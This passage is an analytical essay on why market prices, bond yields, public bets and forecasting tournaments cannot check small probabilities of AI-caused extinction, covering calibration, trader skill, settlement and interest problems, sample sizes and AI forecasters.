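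The second result shows that good outcomes may not be enough either. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can still make calibrated forecasts of it, provided that she can choose some of her forecasts at random. A simplified version of the method works like this:

1. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and keeps a tally of how often it rained after each forecast.
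2. It can't have rained less than 0% of the time after a forecast of 0%, or more than 100% of the time after a forecast of 100%. So somewhere on the scale there is either a forecast with a tally that is about right, or a neighbouring pair, say 30% and 40%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one.
3. If a tally is about right, she repeats that forecast. Otherwise she picks between the neighbouring pair at random, with odds that depend on how far off each tally is.
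4. If it rains after she says 40%, or stays dry after she says 30%, the tally for that forecast improves. The right odds keep all the errors small in the long run, whatever the weather does.

The random choice is essential. If the weather could depend on her forecast, it could rain whenever she said less than 50% and stay dry otherwise, and she would never be calibrated. This can't happen if she decides her forecast by a coin toss that nobody can predict.

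She never looks at a cloud or a pressure chart, yet she would pass a calibration test. Nothing suggests that prediction markets work this way, and their ability to separate events that happen from events that don't shows that traders know something about those events. But the theorem means that we can't tell from a calibrated record alone whether a forecaster understands what she is forecasting. Her method also needs a steady supply of outcomes to correct her tallies. Forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have one, so they can't achieve calibration even by her method.

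### Errors that disappear in the average

Market prices can look calibrated overall and still be wrong about one kind of event, like the imaginary 17% forecasts that came true more often in technology than in politics. Le gives an example from political contracts one to three hours before closing. Their overall slope was 0.93, which looks close to perfect. But the slope was 1.08 for contracts about the Trump administration, which made up 63% of the trades, and 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College. For the small number of trades about the Biden administration, it was −0.14, meaning that higher prices went with fewer payouts. Prices in some of these groups were badly wrong, but the errors largely cancelled out in the overall slope.

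Errors can also be concentrated at one end of the price range. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Most low and middling prices were close to calibrated, but six hours before the day's peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents paid out about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Fitting a smooth correction to all the prices brought no clear improvement, because only a small group of contracts had the large error.

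Dawid's theorem suggests a stricter test. His forecaster expects to be calibrated over all her forecasts, and also over any long series of them chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as all forecasts made on Mondays or all forecasts about epidemics. A critic could likewise ask prediction markets to be calibrated within each subject, horizon and price range. Kalshi's sports prices would do well in the last two days before closing, and its political prices would fail.

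The stricter test can't be applied to rare disasters because nobody has the outcome data it needs, and a good overall record doesn't show that forecasts of such disasters are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 10,000 events. For 9,990 of them, covering sport, politics and the weather, 5% is exactly right. The other ten are unprecedented disasters, each with a true chance of 0.05%, so her forecasts for them are a hundred times too high. About 500 of the 10,000 events happen, or 5.0%, the same rate we would expect if 5% had been right for the disasters too.

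## Why a market cannot price human extinction as it prices an election

In a market on an ordinary question, someone who noticed that a 5% price was a hundred times too high could profit by betting against it, which would push the price down. Whether anyone would do the same in a market on human extinction depends on what makes market prices accurate.

### The few traders who make prices accurate

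The usual explanation for prediction markets' success is the wisdom of crowds. Many people each know a little, and combining their opinions cancels out many of their errors. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) tested this explanation on Polymarket's trades from 2023 to 2025, which came from 1.72 million accounts and were worth $13.76 billion. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of their working paper, roughly 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

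To tell skill from luck, the researchers simulated each account's trading 10,000 times, picking the direction of the trades at random. They then compared the account's real profit with the simulated profits. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), a separate paper that uses this test, gives the cut-off: an account counts as skilled if random trading would do as well less than 5% of the time. For example, someone who wins all of five equal bets at 50 cents would pass, because random choices win all five only once in 32 tries. Someone who wins four out of four would fail, because that happens once in 16. The accounts divided as follows:

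| Group | Result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Profits too large to put down to chance | 3.1% |
| Market makers | Earn money by offering both to buy and to sell | 0.1% |
| Lucky winners | Profits that chance could explain | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Losses that chance could explain | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | Losses too large to put down to chance | 6.4% |

The 3.1% is weak evidence by itself, because up to 5% of accounts would pass by luck if everyone traded at random. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another, compared with no more than about 5% expected by luck. In a parallel test of actively managed mutual funds, only about 10% stayed skilled. Large profits were a poor guide to skill. Only 12% of the biggest winners did better than the simulations, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money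 on a separate set of events.

Election markets show why it matters that skilled people can bet heavily. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that 86% of Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were men and half were under 30, but their politics didn't bias the price. Where traders lived helped predict which side they took, except among those with more than 100 trades, who accounted for most of the volume. On PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, people's bets followed their party more closely.

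Skilled traders also need information to trade on. The skilled accounts on Polymarket include sports bettors, weather modellers and people who trade on scheduled news, and a few may have secret information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) flags 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on non-public information, and mentions a regulator's case about an Army service member and classified intelligence on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Some people also know a company's earnings before they are announced. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram says that prices one day before an announcement were right 78% of the time about whether a firm would beat analysts' forecasts, compared with 62% for the analysts.

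Good traders have relevant information, and a market identifies them by paying them when questions resolve. Neither condition holds well for extinction. Employees of AI companies may know things about unreleased models that the public doesn't, but nobody has seen advance data that would show whether people will control much more powerful systems. And no trader has ever made or lost money from the resolution of a question about whether AI will kill everyone this century, so profits can't show whose opinion on it deserves weight.

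Pricing errors can last when no informed traders bet against them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes an experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Researchers placed trades at random, and the resulting price changes persisted for weeks. The effect was larger in markets with fewer traders.

### A contract nobody can collect on

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone within ten years, and Eva thinks the chance is 50%. She would pay up to 50 cents for an election contract with the same odds. But this contract pays only if she and everyone she might leave the money to are dead, so she has no financial reason to pay even 1 cent for it.

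Someone who fears human extinction has a reason to sell a Yes contract, which pays a dollar if extinction happens. If a buyer offers her 10 cents, she can take it knowing that she would owe the dollar only if everyone were dead. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible would also sell. Since the most and least worried people want to make the same trade, no one can tell from the price which of them is right, or even which opinion is more common.

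Eva might still buy at 3 cents if she hoped to resell at 6 cents after some alarming news. But the next buyer couldn't collect on extinction either, and would be relying on a third buyer. A price that depends on these hopes would reflect the mood of future traders.

The problem is less severe for an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors. If AI killed a third of humanity, surviving traders could still collect their winnings, as long as the exchange, the banks and the courts still worked. Traders who doubted they could collect would pay less for the contract than the probability they gave the catastrophe, so the price would probably be too low.

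Traders using play money don't have to worry about being alive to spend their winnings, but a market on extinction is still hard to settle. In September 2024, a Manifold market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 7%. Another on nearly the same question, which Manifold would cancel in 2027, stood at 12%. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists both as related questions. The cancellation rule may not explain the whole gap, but it gave traders in the second market little reason to care about what happened after 2027.

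### The cost of waiting ten years

A high price wouldn't prove that anyone expects extinction, because traders who think the price is too high may not find betting against it worth the wait. At an interest rate of 4% a year, 68 cents in a savings account grows to about $1 in ten years, so a promise of $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, even to someone certain to receive it.

Suppose the exchange pays no interest on stakes, and the Yes contract on extinction trades at 20 cents. Farid is sure that AI won't kill everyone. He could buy the No contract for 80 cents and collect $1 in ten years, but that would return only 2.3% a year, and his savings account pays 4%, so he doesn't bet. Betting against extinction beats his savings account only when Yes costs more than about 32 cents, which brings No below 68 cents. If Yes costs less than that, traders may not push its price down, even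 if they all agree with Farid.

In general, the Yes price can reach 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T dollars before betting against it earns more than interest would, where r is the annual interest rate and T is the number of years until the contract settles. At 4%, this limit is less than 1 cent two months before an election, so interest hardly matters there, but it is about 95 cents for a contract on extinction by the end of 2100. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, puts the yield on ten-year US government bonds at 5.10% on 15 October, which would raise the limit for a ten-year contract from 32 cents at 4% to 39 cents.

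An exchange can solve this problem by paying the going interest rate on stakes. Farid would then have a reason to bet against a 20-cent price. Eva would too, even though she thinks extinction is as likely as not, because she can enjoy her winnings only if people survive. Paying interest would therefore push the price towards zero whatever traders believed.

### Paying the pessimist first

Paying the pessimist in advance is one way to make a bet on extinction worth winning. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes such a bet, made in 2017 between the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth by then.

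Yudkowsky gets to spend $100 even if he is right, which solves the payment problem. The probability we can infer from his bet depends on how he values money over time. If a dollar in 2030 matters as much to him as a dollar in 2017, he gains only if he puts the chance of doom above 50%. If he values money 2% less for each year he waits, the threshold falls to about 35%. At 5.5% a year it falls to zero, because $100 growing at that rate doubles in 13 years.

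Caplan recognises this, and describes the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) will stay below 5.5%. His own side of it is even weaker evidence about extinction. If he would otherwise have saved the $100 until 2030, extinction would have made those savings useless to him too, so he only has to compare what Yudkowsky would pay him with what a bank would pay him if people survive. Yudkowsky could likewise compare the bet with a bank loan, which he wouldn't have to repay after extinction either. If he could borrow at less than 5.5% after inflation, the loan would be the better deal however likely he thought extinction was.

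People may also accept these bets for reasons other than profit. The terms of Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers that the world survive, and is trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to help it survive. This is partly a joke, but odds accepted for such a reason are a poor guide to probability.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, repeats the deal with a new opponent, paying $250 now for $500 after inflation if the world survives until 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years means a real interest rate of at least 19%. Accepting that rate is stronger evidence of pessimism, since many people can borrow at lower rates. Caplan also says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, and thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This seems too quick,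 because someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 20% has, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of having to live with the debt.

The terms of an agreed bet are also compatible with a very wide range of beliefs. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet of €10,000 that AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2027. The pessimist thought that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. The optimist put the annual risk of extinction at one in 10 million. They could agree on terms because their estimates were so far apart, but we can't tell from those terms where the true probability lies between the two estimates.

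Such bets would be hard to turn into a large market because the optimist has to trust a stranger to repay him years later. An exchange would normally deal with this by making the pessimist deposit the money he might owe, but then he couldn't spend what he had received, so he would lose the advantage of being paid first.

### Reading extinction risk from interest rates

Bond markets are far larger than prediction markets, and investors already use them to plan decades ahead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead. When many people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise.

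In the simplest version of their model, the real interest rate is r = ρ + g/σ, where ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one period to another. If ρ is 1%, g is 1% and σ is 1, the rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A risk of extinction acts like extra impatience, so a 1% chance each year adds about one percentage point to the rate.

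Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite studies from Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, or after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. But these studies concern individuals' deaths, and a change in some people's saving needn't move interest rates across an economy.

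In their original essay, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that the real yield on 30-year US bonds was about 3% in August, close to an 18-year high.

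Fear of extinction is only one possible explanation for that rise. If ordinary impatience and growth explain two of the three points, as in the example above, the third could reflect a 1% annual chance of extinction, which adds up to 26% over 30 years. It could equally reflect an extra point of growth. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank favours an explanation of this kind. The third point could also have nothing to do with the distant future. Analysts quoted by CNA point to heavy borrowing by governments and by AI companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025.

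Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, investors responded to an average release by lowering either their forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. If 30 such reductions in the estimated chance had lasted and added up, investors would have lowered it by three percentage points, which is hard to believe.

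The extreme outcomes in this model include both extinction and an economy so rich that nobody needs savings. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), shows that the two affect asset prices identically, because money stops mattering in either case. Bond prices therefore can't show whether investors expect extinction or extreme wealth.

Other models explain the falling yields without any loss of confidence in AI. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't distinguish between the explanations.

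Interest rates would be an imprecise measure of extinction risk even if economists agreed on the model. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.07% a year and would raise rates by roughly 0.07 percentage points. The ten-year yield fell by more than that, 0.09 points, on 15 October 2026 alone, so an investor who could see only bond yields could not tell a 5% chance from a 0.05% chance.

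### Warning signs and other people's forecasts

A market can settle questions about events that might come before a catastrophe. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that pays Karnofsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044. One test is whether world output, adjusted for inflation, has reached at least four times an earlier level. People can measure that, and the winner will still be alive to collect the money.

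Markets on warning signs help with part of the problem. Suppose traders put a 40% chance on some warning sign, and everyone agrees that catastrophe is very unlikely without it. Someone who thinks the sign would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe gets 4% overall, while someone who thinks it would bring a 0.1% chance gets 0.04%. The market provides the 40%, but no exchange can settle their hundredfold disagreement about the chance of catastrophe if the sign appears. If it did appear, their estimates would rise to 10% and 0.1%, and they would still disagree by a factor of a hundred.

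Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so they can be scored without waiting for the outcome. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for questions that wouldn't resolve for decades. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked in some real settings. When researchers tried it on questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

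The method assumes that careful work brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. If both assumptions hold, a forecaster's best strategy is to work out the right answer and expect others to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI extinction because there is so little evidence about that risk. The second is weaker now that the tournament's results are public. If the tournament were repeated, a forecaster could look up the superforecasters' earlier median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, which was 0.38%, and submit a number close to it.

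Suppose a forecaster has good reasons for believing 0.01% but expects the others to stay near 0.38%. She earns a better score by hiding her reasons and reporting a number near 0.38%. Traders on an election market make the most money by being right when everyone else is wrong, but under reciprocal scoring this can lower her score unless she persuades the others first.

### Forecasting well without money

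Defenders of the strong claim can reply that good forecasting doesn't need a market. The Good Judgment Project asked people for probabilities and scored their forecasts after each question resolved, and its superforecasters did very well without staking their own money.

The project also compared this method with markets in an experiment described by Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. Researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events over two seasons, either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in a poll. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and corrected the combined forecasts for their usual errors.

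This experiment used play money, so it doesn't show that polls beat markets with real stakes. The wider evidence on whether real money improves forecasts is mixed. *Crowds Believe in You* cites one study in which play-money markets forecast sport about as well as real-money markets, and another in which real money improved accuracy on other events.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and colleagues, 2024), a later study, gives the reply more support. It used data from the same project to compare polls with two kinds of market. The sample covered 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years, according to Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets*. Markets and polls were equally good at identifying the best forecasters, and small groups of these forecasters did well under both systems. This fits the findings from Polymarket, where a minority of skilled traders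 also produced most of the accuracy.

The reply therefore answers the payment and interest problems. People who want a probability of extinction don't need a market price, because they can ask forecasters who have proved themselves on other questions. The Good Judgment Project showed that forecasters can do without money, but it didn't show that they can do without known outcomes, because every part of its method used them. The researchers needed outcomes to find the best forecasters, to decide how much weight to give each person, and to learn which errors to correct.

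Polymarket's accuracy on elections and earnings doesn't directly support an estimate of AI extinction, because the process that produced that accuracy can't operate on extinction. At most, it supports the idea that some people forecast much better than others and can be identified from outcomes. Anyone who wants to trust superforecasters on extinction has to argue that their judgement remains good on a question that has never been used to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

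An individual who has never had her forecasts scored gets even less support. If she defends a 20% chance of AI catastrophe by citing the accuracy of prediction markets, she is relying on the record of market prices, not of individual forecasters. Two-thirds of Polymarket's accounts lost money while those prices were forming, and most of the big winners couldn't be distinguished from lucky guessers. She may have excellent reasons for saying 20%, but people have to judge those reasons directly, since neither a market nor a tournament has tested her.

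## How many outcomes it takes to check a small probability

A tournament could test a forecaster if enough of her forecasts resolved. A few dozen outcomes give a rough idea of how good her forecasts are near 50%. Small probabilities take more outcomes to check, because the events seldom happen and we learn very little each time one doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a long list of unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, the chance of seeing no events in n questions is 0.99ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a claim at the 95% level when the results would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the claim were true. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298, so it takes about 300 questions with no events to reject the 1% forecasts. For 0.1% forecasts, it takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. For small probabilities,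 the number of questions needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability.

| Stated probability | Questions without a single event needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2100) | about 790 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.05% | about 6,000 |

These figures apply only when the events never happen. If the forecaster says 1% and the true chance is 0.5%, a few of the events will happen, and it takes about 2,000 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error.

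Large disagreements take fewer outcomes to settle. Suppose the two people who say 5% and 0.05% each give their figure for every one of 60 unrelated events, and one of them is right. If none of the events happens, we can reject the 5%, because it implied only a 4.6% chance of that result. If at least one happens, we can reject the 0.05%, because it implied only a 3% chance of that. So 60 outcomes of the right kind could settle a hundredfold disagreement.

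The questions also have to be independent. Suppose 300 questions cover 30 crises, ten on each, and the ten questions about a crisis always resolve the same way. They then provide only as much evidence as 30 independent questions. A forecaster who correctly gave each event a 1% chance would see no events 74% of the time, so we would learn almost nothing from a record with no events.

### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

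In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that the problem is far worse than this. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities, and F always reports them. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of earning the better average score.

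Call G's minimum e, so that e = 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of questions with a true probability below e. On those questions, F's expected logarithmic score is better by an amount of order e. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is of order e² for the logarithmic score and, by the same reasoning, e³ for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance due to luck at about 0.1 per question, so luck typically moves the average score over N questions by √(0.1/N). To detect F's advantage despite this variation, N has to be about 1/e⁴ for the logarithmic score, or a hundred million questions, and about 1/e⁶ for the Brier score, or a trillion. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks (the risks of rare, extreme events) is "empirically undetectable".

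This calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Nearly all the luck in their scores then comes from questions on which they would have agreed. F might do badly, for example, because several events that really had a 90% chance didn't happen. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99% of them, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between their total scores.

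The answer is very different if F and G forecast the same questions. This calculation is a rough approximation and isn't Narayanan and Kapoor's. When the true probability p is below e, F gains about e − p on G if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(e/p) if it does. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage in logarithmic score is e²/4, or 0.000025 per question, and its variance is also about e²/4. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, its expected advantage over N questions has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation. That requires N = 1.645² × 4/e², or roughly 100,000 questions, of which about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. For the Brier score, the average advantage is e³/3 and the variance is about e⁴/3, so the number of questions is similar.

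| Score | F and G answer different questions | F and G answer the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 100,000 |
| Brier | about a trillion | about 80,000 |

(Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors, which would raise their 100 million to about two billion.)

A tester doesn't need F to show that G is miscalibrated. The events that G puts at exactly 1% happen 0.5% of the time on average, so checking about 2,000 of those forecasts would probably reveal the error.

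"Empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an overall score can hide this kind of error, even in a good test. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave several AI forecasters the same 1,417 questions and could detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004. Suppose a tenth of the questions in such a test were about events with a true chance of 0.05%, and one forecaster said 5% for all of them. Being wrong by a factor of a hundred would worsen that forecaster's average score by only 0.00025. To find the error, somebody would have to look at the forecaster's small probabilities separately.

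There aren't a thousand independent, resolved questions that resemble AI catastrophe. A forecaster's results on a thousand questions about coups, dam failures and bank collapses would show how well she estimates small probabilities in general, but applying those results to AI raises the reference class problem again. Slow-moving events also take a long time to resolve. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of two things that rarely change: national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Researchers could not score all of them until 2022.

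### Why predicting no change looks best until the disaster comes

Until enough outcomes have been observed, the worse forecaster can have the better score. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Petra correctly says 2% every year, and Hugo says 0.1%. In each quiet year, Hugo's logarithmic score is better than Petra's by about 0.02. In a disaster year he scores −6.9 and she scores −3.9, which cancels the lead he would gain over about 156 quiet years. Petra will almost certainly have the better total score in the long run. But there is a 67% chance that the first 20 years pass without a disaster, and anyone choosing a forecaster by score at that point would choose Hugo.

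This gives some reason to worry about superforecasters' low estimates of unprecedented risks. Organisers picked them for their results over a few years, and expecting little to change would have served them well on many of the questions. But the worry has limits. If a tournament covers a hundred unrelated disasters, each with a 2% chance per year, about two will happen every year and Hugo's record will soon look terrible. Superforecasters have also answered plenty of questions on which something did change. And somebody who said 20% every year would rightly have a worse record than either Petra or Hugo.

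An outcome can sometimes be evidence that an estimate was too low. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* recounts. This one result doesn't refute the 2.3% estimate, since about one in 43 events given that probability should happen. But under the logarithmic score, the superforecasters would need about 20 similar questions on which the event didn't happen to make up what they lost to the experts on this one.

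Extinction forecasts can be scored only where extinction didn't happen, so the lowest probability always scores best. If a thousand planets each had a 20% chance of destroying themselves this century, about 800 would survive. On those, a forecaster who said 0% would get a perfect score, and one who correctly said 20% would get a worse one. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% when the event happens, but nobody would be left on the other 200 or so planets to apply it.

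Surviving the century would also provide little evidence about the risk. Someone who starts out thinking that 5% and 0.05% are equally likely to be the right estimate for this century should, if alive in 2100, give the 5% estimate a 49% chance of being right and the 0.05% estimate 51%. Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to score, but the first outcome that could support a high estimate would still be a catastrophe.

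### Good forecasts of ordinary days and bad forecasts of storms

Weather forecasters have far more outcomes to check than people who study catastrophes do, and their experience shows that forecasts can be well calibrated overall but not for extremes. A full forecast of tomorrow's wind gives a probability for every possible speed. To check such forecasts, forecasters usually look at where each day's actual speed fell within that day's forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, the speed falls in the lowest tenth of the distribution on a tenth of days, in the next tenth on another tenth, and so on.

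Forecasts can pass this check and still be wrong about storms. Suppose they imply that the wind will exceed 60 miles an hour on 5 days in 1,000, but it does so on 20. If 15 fewer days than forecast have strong winds below that speed, about 100 days still fall in the top tenth, so a chart of the tenths looks fine.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test with two conditions. Let Y be the speed and F(t) the forecast probability that Y is at most t, where t is a high threshold. First, the fraction of days when Y exceeds t must match the average of 1 − F(t). Second, the forecasts must be right about how far Y exceeds t on those days, so that (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

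Three kinds of model for forecasting British wind speeds, from simple formulas to generative AI, all failed the test for extreme winds. Changing the training to penalise errors in the extremes helped, but it made the forecasts of ordinary winds worse.

For AI, the counterparts of these two conditions are how often catastrophes happen and how bad they are. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview with one of the tournament's organisers, reports that superforecasters gave a 2% chance to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while AI experts gave 12%. For human extinction from AI by the same date, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that superforecasters expected about one such catastrophe in five to kill everyone,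 and experts about one in four. Ratios of group medians are crude, but the two groups seem to disagree much more about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad it would be, and no outcomes are available to check either group's forecasts.

Scores give human forecasters a similar reason to concentrate on ordinary questions. F's advantage over G under the Brier score was only a third of a millionth of a point per question. A forecaster could improve their score far more by reading about next month's elections than by spending the same time working out whether some remote danger has a 1% or 0.01% chance of happening.

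### Percentages and "1 in X"

People have to be able to state a small probability reliably before anyone can test it. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that most people can't. The public's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI fell sharply when the question asked for "1 in X", and the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The new format and the examples of rare events that came with it could each have caused the drop. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some people the rare events as percentages and others common events, such as the roll of a die, as "1 in X".

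Other research suggests that format itself has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more worrying than a risk of "5%". Someone trying to express a fixed amount of worry might therefore give a lower probability when asked for "1 in X", which matches the direction of the change in the survey. This seems unlikely to explain a drop by a factor of several hundred thousand. The same paper recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1%, and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. By that advice, the disagreement between 5% and 0.05% is clearer as 500 in 10,000 against 5 in 10,000.

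Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but exaggerate their chances once asked about them. A survey about extinction could therefore inflate the estimates it collects. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, partly with simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true chances. A computer can run such a world millions of times, which would provide plenty of outcomes. This would be a good test of whether people can handle tiny probabilities, though success wouldn't show that they know anything about AI.

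Karger told 80,000 Hours that experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from causes such as asteroids at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and that superforecasters gave almost the same answer. Both groups could therefore give very small numbers when they thought the evidence called for them, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI probably isn't just the smallest percentage they could imagine. However, estimates of asteroid risk are published, so the agreement between the groups may show only that they consulted similar sources. Karger also said he knew of no experimental evidence on the best way to ask for low probabilities.

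### Whether AI forecasters can supply the missing evidence

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people, or nearly so. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that its tests could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. In Metaculus's spring 2026 results, its professional forecasters still beat the bots.

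AI forecasters can answer far more questions than people can. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench, counts only 57 resolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites that the superforecasters answered. If they had said 1% for all 57, and 1% had been the correct probability each time, there would still have been a 56% chance that none of the events happened. Some AI systems have answered about 3,000 such questions. On about half of them, the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so either the event or its failure to happen looked unlikely. Those questions may be enough to expose an AI system that behaves like G. Researchers can also compare systems directly because the set of questions is shared.

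Some bots are deliberately designed to behave like G. Many people who build successful forecasting bots cap their predictions, because a bot that misreads one question and answers with near-certainty can lose a season's gains. When a capped bot gives its lowest allowed probability, the cap is a safety measure, so the forecast is little evidence of how unlikely the event is.

More forecasts on the same questions don't produce more outcomes, though. Dominus's data contain 423,396 resolved forecasts on those 3,000 or so questions, or roughly 140 per outcome. Asking the same AI again doesn't help much either. Liptay and colleagues ran one AI agent eight times on 200 questions they had chosen for their difficulty. On 89 of them, all eight runs gave a probability on the wrong side of 50%.

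Their questions were about events in late 2025, and the agents could search only web pages saved before the outcomes were known. This method, called pastcasting, lets researchers score forecasts without waiting for outcomes. It works only if the AI didn't learn the answers in training, and one newer model did seem to know things it shouldn't have. With enough old documents, researchers could test AI systems on thousands of rare past events, which would be a real improvement on the human record, but the archives contain no AI catastrophes.

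AI forecasts may also depend on human ones. On ForecastBench, competitors see a recent market price for each market question. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and Dominus found none that had clearly beaten it after adjusting for the number of entries. The benchmark's own baseline models lack the tools that many competitors use, and without the price they did barely better than always answering 50%. Forecasts of human extinction have no informative market price to start from.

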